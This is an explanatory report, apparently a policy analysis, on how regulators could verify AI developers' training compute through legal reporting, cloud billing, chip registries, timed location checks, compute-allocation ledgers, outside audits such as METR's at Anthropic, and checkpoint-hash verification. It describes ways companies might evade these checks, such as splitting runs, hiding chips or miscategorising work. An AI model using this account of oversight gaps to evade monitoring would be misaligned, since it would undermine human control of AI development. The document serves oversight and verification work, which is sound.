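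Many countries do not require developers to report training compute, data or energy use. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, companies are expected to cooperate with the government but have no duty to report training inputs.

### Can regulators trust the figures?

Legal liability makes a reported figure more trustworthy than one published in a blog post. To report a false figure, a company would have to get it past engineers who know how long the training run took, accountants who paid for the chips, and lawyers who could face consequences themselves. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. A report also commits the company to a specific number, which an investigator can compare with other evidence years later.

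Liability deters a company more when the fine is larger and the company is more likely to get caught. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. If the company thought it had a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be €30 million, which it might accept to avoid months of delay. California's limit of $1 million per violation is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. None of these laws requires an independent measurement of training compute, so the chance of detection may be low.

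A company may be able to understate its compute without lying, because the EU accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure and developers can disagree honestly about what to count. A regulator would need a developer's logs, and probably its internal messages, to prove that the developer deliberately reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10^25. A tenfold understatement should be much easier to prove.

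In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want auditing to be mandatory and independent. They were writing about safety evaluations, but the argument applies at least as well to compute, because an auditor can examine chip logs and invoices and needs to make fewer subjective judgements.

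Reporting seems to take only modest effort. The recommended lengths of the written answers on the EU's form add up to about 3,000 words, and developers need to know their compute anyway to plan a run. Keeping detailed records of data can take much more work, especially for a small company that uses other people's datasets. Exempting small developers from some of those duties makes sense, but a large company has little reason to object to the work of reporting one compute total.

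A company that wants to stay below a threshold to avoid a duty may train a less capable model, or just move compute from pre-training into something the regulator doesn't count. Regulators who see only the figures above the threshold can't tell whether companies are clustering just below it.

The EU is better placed than the American states to notice models that fall just below a compute threshold. The developer of a proprietary general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to submit a notification, but it must still record the compute on the documentation form, and the AI Office can ask for it. The states require no such record. They could fix this with fairly little added burden by making developers report compute at a tenth of the threshold for the heavier safety duties. A developer would then have to shrink its model drastically or falsify the figure to avoid reporting.

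## Records held by cloud companies and chip sellers

Lying about a training run is riskier for a developer when another company has its own record of the run. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which count the hours in order to bill for them. The cloud company wants to charge for every hour, and the developer will dispute any hour it didn't get, so the total they agree on is probably close to the truth. A regulator could compare that total with what the developer declared.

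Governments already require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies could play the same role for compute. The task would be smaller, since far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can offer bank accounts.

### What a cloud company already knows

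Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed people at six of the providers. Most of the useful records already exist, because providers need them for billing and maintenance.

| Record | What it can show | Could a customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Who is renting | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
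| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether the chips are working on one large job | Yes, but the work would probably become less efficient |
| Activity of each chip and its memory (only some providers collect this) | How hard the chips are working | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | What the customer is training | Providers normally can't look |

Providers also meter traffic in and out of the data centre, which can help show whether chips elsewhere took part in the same run. They see less when they rent out "bare metal" servers, on which the customer controls all the software, but they still control the network.

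### From a bill to a maximum

Suppose a cloud company's bills show that a developer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days. That is 28.8 million chip-hours, or 1.04 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the most those chips could have done is:

1.04 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

The bill doesn't show which number format the developer used, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the maximum to about 2.05 × 10^26. At realistic utilisation, the actual total would be well below either figure.

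| Developer declares | Share of 16-bit peak | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 293% | Impossible on these chips, even in 8-bit |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 39% | Plausible for one long run |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9% | Most of the chip time probably went to something else |

Calculating the maximum compute a customer could have used is most useful for ruling customers out. A customer who rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours can't have reached 10^25 FLOP on those chips, even in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, so a regulator can ignore them.

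A bill is much less useful for proving that a developer understated its compute, which is the lie a regulator would worry about most. At 40% utilisation, the declared run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP accounts for only about 6.3 million of the 28.8 million chip-hours. The developer may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, but the bill would look the same if the developer had lied. The regulator would at least know to ask how the remaining chip-hours were used.

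Regulators should check estimates of how many chips a training run needs before basing a rule on them. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But at the H100's peak 16-bit speed and the same utilisation, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A rule that covered only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could cross the threshold.

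Counters on the chips can give a tighter estimate, because they record how much work each chip did. Even this estimate is an upper limit, since some of the work may not have contributed to the model.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who use very large amounts of compute. The companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. The government would adjust the threshold over time to avoid burdening ordinary customers.

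Heim and colleagues developed the idea further, proposing that a cloud company keep most records to itself but report very large training runs and cases where it had good reason to suspect a violation. It could also refuse to provide the chips until the customer proved it had notified the government. To catch customers hiding behind shell companies, providers could use the checks banks run on high-risk clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns the business.

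The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version on 29 January 2024. According to the National Law Review, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule would have left out American customers, so regulators couldn't have used it to check what American developers declared. It would also have covered every foreign customer, however small, which critics said would harm privacy and American competitiveness without doing much to stop hackers.

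The proposal implemented a January 2021 executive order and part of President Biden's since-revoked 2023 order on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. There has been no sign of a final version since.

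Part of the idea has since returned through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces those controls, had not treated renting out cloud computing as an export. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access to chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

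In November, BIS issued its own rule, which it says will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, operators presumably have to find out who owns their customers, which was a large part of the 2024 proposal. But the rule targets access by particular countries and doesn't appear to require anyone to report how much compute an American or European developer used.

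### A register of chips

A chip registry could cover the chips that developers buy for themselves, which don't appear in cloud bills. It would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its sales, location and eventual destruction. The number of chips registered to each owner would set a maximum on its compute, as a cloud bill does. A company with 100,000 registered H100s, for example, could perform at most 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training.

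The registry would have to follow resales, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. It would also need proof that chips reported as retired are out of use. Otherwise an owner could report 5,000 working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers can increasingly train one model across several of them, whereas all the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Inspectors would count the chips at the factory or in a declared data centre, then use cameras or features of the chips to check that they stay where they should.

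### How a chip can show where it is

The leading method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. A chip can delay its reply, but that only makes it seem farther away. Scher and Thiergart warn that the main danger is someone extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location.

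IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location verification is feasible and relatively cheap. By one estimate, setting up and running a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compared timed signals with alternatives such as GPS, video inspections and inventory software. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Only timed signals and physical inspections met the team's four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in the signals and recommends inspections as a supplement.

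That strong result comes from a simulation, and the practical trials made public so far tested something else. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, notes that American authorities have also hidden trackers in some chip shipments. These trackers can reveal a smuggling route, but they provide little information about where the chips go once someone unpacks them.

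### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that, a week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By November the Senate was considering adding the measure to its annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

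The bill wouldn't necessarily lead to timed signals. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and the department could choose on-site audits. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text asks only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so surprise visits would be much better.

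Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

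A more basic limitation for checking training compute is that the bill covers only chips that go abroad, so it would add nothing about the American data centres where many leading developers train their models. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be running an American company's cloud services or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

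### Where the records run out

The biggest gap in cloud records involves developers that own their data centres, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, because the company keeping the records is also the one the regulator wants to check. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and having regulators inspect these sites directly.

Renting computing power doesn't guarantee an independent record of its use. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon does to Anthropic. Even a rival such as SpaceX may not want to upset a customer as large as Anthropic.

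A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues thought this would be impractical because they expected each new generation of models to need about ten times more compute. If the threshold were just above existing models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each. That argument now looks weaker because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs only two providers, each handling 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Providers could pool their records, but this might expose trade secrets and break competition law. They could also report how much computing power a customer rents at once, which would reveal a very large cluster even if the customer left before reaching the threshold.

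Customer confidentiality limits the detail in these records. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code or data, so they can count a customer's chip-hours but usually can't confirm which model was trained with them. Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to counting, because it protects individuals more than companies.

Collecting records on foreign customers is harder. The EU's top court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and requiring cloud companies to report on European customers could lead to similar legal challenges. Customers may also fear that governments will use the records for spying. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies report to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information. If only one country had reporting rules, developers could rent computing power in another.

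Cloud records and registries both miss smuggled chips. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If they were all H100s, fewer than a tenth of them would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A registry that started with new sales would also miss the millions of chips already in use, unless their owners declared them.

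### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips. Some appear at more than one level because they have an easy version and a harder one.

| Readiness | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of customs data, physical inspections, export controls |
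| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identification, chip registries, software-based location checks |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, cryptographic proof of training, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only if several parties approve it |

The ratings are based on published research rather than new tests, and some look generous. The survey rates software that recognises AI training as usable now when customers cooperate, because it reached 95% accuracy in experiments. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer. The survey rates customer identification one level lower. A single company can already do it easily, but cloud companies would have to coordinate to catch customers who split their work between them.

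A trustworthy counter on every chip would solve several of these problems, including the lack of an independent record at sites that developers own. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so an owner might be able to tamper with them. The survey cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By that estimate, if chipmakers began at the start of 2027, regulators couldn't rely on the mechanisms until between 2032 and 2035.

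## Auditing how a company divides its compute

Until chips have counters that regulators can trust, an audit of how a company used its chips has to start from the company's own records. Those records have to cover the whole company, because the final training runs for its released models use only a small part of its research compute.

### Most research compute never reaches a released model

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

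| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs by converting Epoch's FLOP estimates to dollars, assuming a utilisation of about 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

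MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

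These are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If experiments were half as efficient, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations. Final runs would still be a small minority, as they were for Olmo 3.

A regulator who knew the exact training compute of every model OpenAI released in 2024 would have accounted for about a tenth of its research compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Lifland argues that delaying large training runs without slowing this research would let unused methods accumulate, which could cause a sudden jump in ability once the runs resumed.

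### Anthropic's first figures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed that leading developers publish how they allocate their compute, which it described as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development a few days earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring how much research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents.

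The first figures covered 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

Both figures are the company's own estimates for a single week. They are shares of research compute alone, so they don't show how large that total was or how much compute went to serving customers. If Anthropic had started a big training run that doubled its research compute, safety's share would have halved to 3% even if it had cancelled no safety projects.

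IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the 6% doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. The 26% in the headline is the share of AI research that Claude led in August. Anthropic calculated it by sorting a sample of about 15,000 tasks and having Claude models judge how each kind of task gets done, so it isn't comparable with the 12% of compute.

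### A ledger of every workload

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a much fuller version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want companies to move compute away from making models more capable and to prove that they have done so.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours, the code and datasets, and links to any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. When a model answers questions for customers or staff, the log would record the user, the model and the amount of text. It would normally include the conversation too, though some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep it. The log would also record whether any of the text was later used in training.

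Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. It would use AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capability work or something else. It would also estimate how much capacity sat idle because of spare chips, breakdowns or newly installed equipment.

The ledger below covers two weeks at an invented company. The company has about 6,000 H100s and 3,600 GB200s, and counts each GB200 as 2.5 H100s.

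| Workload | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-hours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | H100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Serving customers |
| Checking for misuse | H100 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Safeguards |
| Training the next model | GB200 | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | Capability |
| Testing new algorithms | GB200 | 300,000 | 750,000 | Capability |
| Coding agents for researchers | H100 | 350,000 | 350,000 | Capability |
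| Studying how models deceive people | H100 | 150,000 | 150,000 | Safety |
| Training a model to follow instructions more reliably | GB200 | 100,000 | 250,000 | Disputed |
| Idle | H100 | 300,000 | 300,000 | Idle |
| Idle | GB200 | 200,000 | 500,000 | Idle |
| **Total** | | **3,200,000** | **5,000,000** | |

The three capability jobs add up to 2.6 million H100-hours, or 52% of the total. Dean and Larsen would include the disputed project as well, because they count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That makes 2.85 million H100-hours:

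2,850,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 57%

If the company also trained on a tenth of its customers' conversations, counting the 100,000 H100-hours that produced those conversations would raise the figure to 59%.

Capability work's share of compute depends heavily on the conversion to H100-hours. If the company had added up chip-hours instead, the share would have been 42%, because most capability work runs on the faster chips. The share also depends on how the company treats idle chips, since capability work took 68% of the compute in use.

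The company would publish this breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute were in the wrong category, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance falls to 45%. Even if the sample included one, a reader would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

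### What an auditor would check

Lifland divides the auditor's job into two parts. The first is to check that the company used the compute the auditor can see as it reported, by examining samples of code and logs or perhaps re-running some of the work. The second is to check that the company has no undeclared compute.

To find hours missing from the ledger, the auditor needs a total from another source, such as cloud bills or purchase records. If those records showed that the invented company had 5.5 million H100-hours available, its ledger would be missing 500,000. If all the missing hours had gone to capability work, the true share of compute spent on that work would be 61% instead of 57%.

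An auditor can use outside estimates for a rough version of this check. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy about 5 billion H100-hours, so the company would need to explain a ledger that showed only 2 billion for the quarter. But some of the money paid for other things and chip prices vary, so the auditor would need the actual contracts to detect a gap as small as 10%.

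Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme would be good enough to enforce a slowdown. A company gains little by falsifying a breakdown that is only for information, but it would gain from every hour it omitted or miscategorized if the breakdown limited how much research it could do. They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong incentives to misreport.

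The 6% error figure is a forecast for a system that hasn't been built. Larsen and Dean acknowledge in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. To get the error that low, an audit would also have to establish how many chips the company has, which may be the harder job.

Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what the audit is for. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it declared. For a company as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025, 6% of capacity was about 104,000 H100-equivalents, enough for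 a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four weeks. An audit that accurate could show that a company had cut its capability research from 66% to 20%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, but it couldn't rule out one hidden training run.

### Capability or safety?

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, outsiders can verify how a company splits its compute between training and inference, or will be able to soon. Separating capability research from safety research is much harder, because both use the same chips and software and often the same experiments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to turn a pre-trained model into a product.

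In the invented ledger, research of all kinds used 3 million H100-hours. Safety's share of that is 5% if the disputed project counts as capability work and 13% if it counts as safety work. Anthropic's 6% could be just as sensitive to its definitions, and another developer's 10% might mean only that it defines safety work differently.

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capability work precisely. Their broad rule makes it harder for a company to relabel ordinary research as safety work, but it would also give a company close to its cap a reason to cancel safety projects that happened to make its models more useful. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that accounting rules should reduce gaming without discouraging companies from making their models safer, and here those two aims conflict.

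Publishing the disputed work on its own line would probably be better. Readers of the invented ledger would then see that capability work took 52% of compute and that another 5% was disputed.

An auditor can't settle these questions without a common standard. CSET says compute is hard to audit because it has no equivalent of the shared financial accounting rules that let investors compare companies. An auditor could confirm that each company had followed its own method correctly and still not know which did more capability research.

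### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how outside auditing might work. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not auditing a compute ledger, but it needed some of the same records.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. METR received data that included training compute in each area, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to its own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026)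 reports that METR didn't try those models itself and hadn't asked to, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. On AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

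Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report showed METR how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research, which nobody could have worked out from the public version. Brinsa compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

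A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of what might slow future progress. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the 80%.

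Even some METR staff were in this position. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The policy requires that progress has doubled in speed, and that the cause is plausibly AI doing the research and not just more compute. Judging the cause requires the kind of compute records METR saw.

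### Who picks the auditor, and what a false statement costs

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It has also shown that it will criticise the company. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, and that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". (METR still agreed with the conclusion, on the basis of other evidence.)

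Auditors also face pressures other than money. An auditor that needs a company's permission to enter may worry about being invited back, and one that the company can replace may go easy on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. This is difficult when the company decides what to redact. Anthropic's plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations would help, because the company would find it harder to influence all of them.

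Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right word for most of this work, because companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. This objection is much weaker for compute, because a claim that capability research took 57% of a company's H100-hours is specific enough to be false, provided the company has published its definitions.

Letting a government regulator read the full audit in confidence seems the best way to deal with the redactions. The regulator could check whether the public summary was fair without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report.

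Dean and Larsen would also put the breakdown where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. The move matters because SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies have begun to make related statements in financial documents. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The word "may" makes this statement hard to disprove, whereas investors and prosecutors could test a specific percentage.

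Liability works best against lies by top executives. It does less to stop employees from hiding work from their managers, or a company from gradually moving its research into categories that the rules don't count. Still, Dean and Larsen expect that executives who are answerable for the reported number would check it carefully, and some of the most useful auditing might happen inside the company before the auditor arrives.

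## Verifying a declared training run

METR could study Anthropic's records because the company gave it access. Rival governments can't count on such cooperation, and neither can a regulator that suspects a company of lying. In the hardest case, a developer or a state declares how it used certain chips, for example that it trained one model on 16,384 H100s for 78 days. A verifier who doesn't trust the declaration needs to confirm it without seeing the model or the training data, which the developer won't hand over because anyone who had them could copy the product.

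### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the best-known plan. Its title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The plan relies on the fact that a model's weights depend on the history of its training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the weights, which change after every batch of data.

At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip, copy its part of the weights to the owner's storage and calculate a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The chip would keep the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts, so the owner couldn't substitute different weights later.

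An inspector can learn little from a fragment of a model alone, so the developer also keeps a training transcript. This contains the data in the order the model processed it, the training settings, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash of some weights on a chip, the developer must supply the transcript of the training that produced those weights.

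The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the declared training, and compares the result with the later one. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so a government that did this for every developer would need as much compute as all of them combined.

Inspectors would use a chip registry to choose which chips to examine, check their serial numbers and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can break its security but will probably leave visible damage.

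The plan has large gaps. Chips already in use may lack the necessary security features. The firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored.

### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction f of the segments between checkpoints is false, a randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f. The chance that n random checks catch at least one false segment is therefore:

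1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. Thirty checks repeat 3% of the training if the run has 1,000 segments, and 0.3% if it has 10,000. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation each check requires but takes more storage. A checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 4.9 terabytes if the developer used 32 bits for each weight and for each of the two running averages that training software typically keeps per weight. A thousand such checkpoints would take up about 4.9 petabytes.

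The formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If repeating it worked only half the time, 30 checks would have a 79% chance of catching a record that was 10% false, instead of 96%. Random checks are also poor at finding a single false segment. If only one of 1,000 segments were false, 30 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

The same arithmetic gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly completes a run of about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. At peak speed the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one, so a random inspection finds evidence 3.6% of the time. Inspecting 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the run would need more chips, and 25 inspections a month would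 give the same chance.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of this size worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the actual stock grew 3.3-fold in 2026, from Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million, the job would now need about 500 inspectors. This still looks manageable, but the number will keep rising as the stock grows unless inspectors look only for larger runs.

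### Proving what data went in

Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised "proof-of-learning" in 2021 for disputes over who owned a model. The real owner could show a transcript of the training run, which a thief would have to invent. Later researchers found ways to fake such transcripts. A developer that wants to hide a violation is harder to guard against than a thief, because it knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a fake than it spent on training.

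*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore set a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The transcript has to be faithful, meaning that the declared data would produce the declared checkpoints. It also has to be unique, so that the developer can't find different data that would pass the same tests.

To make the transcript unique, the developer fixes its data before training starts. It hashes every document, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number, and hashes the result:

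seed = hash(hash of document 1, hash of document 2, …, random number)

The seed is calculated from hashes of the training documents, and it determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later changes one letter in one document, the seed and the data order both change, and the new order will not match the checkpoints. The verifier needs only the hashes to recalculate the seed.

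To test whether the transcript is faithful, the verifier uses the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text

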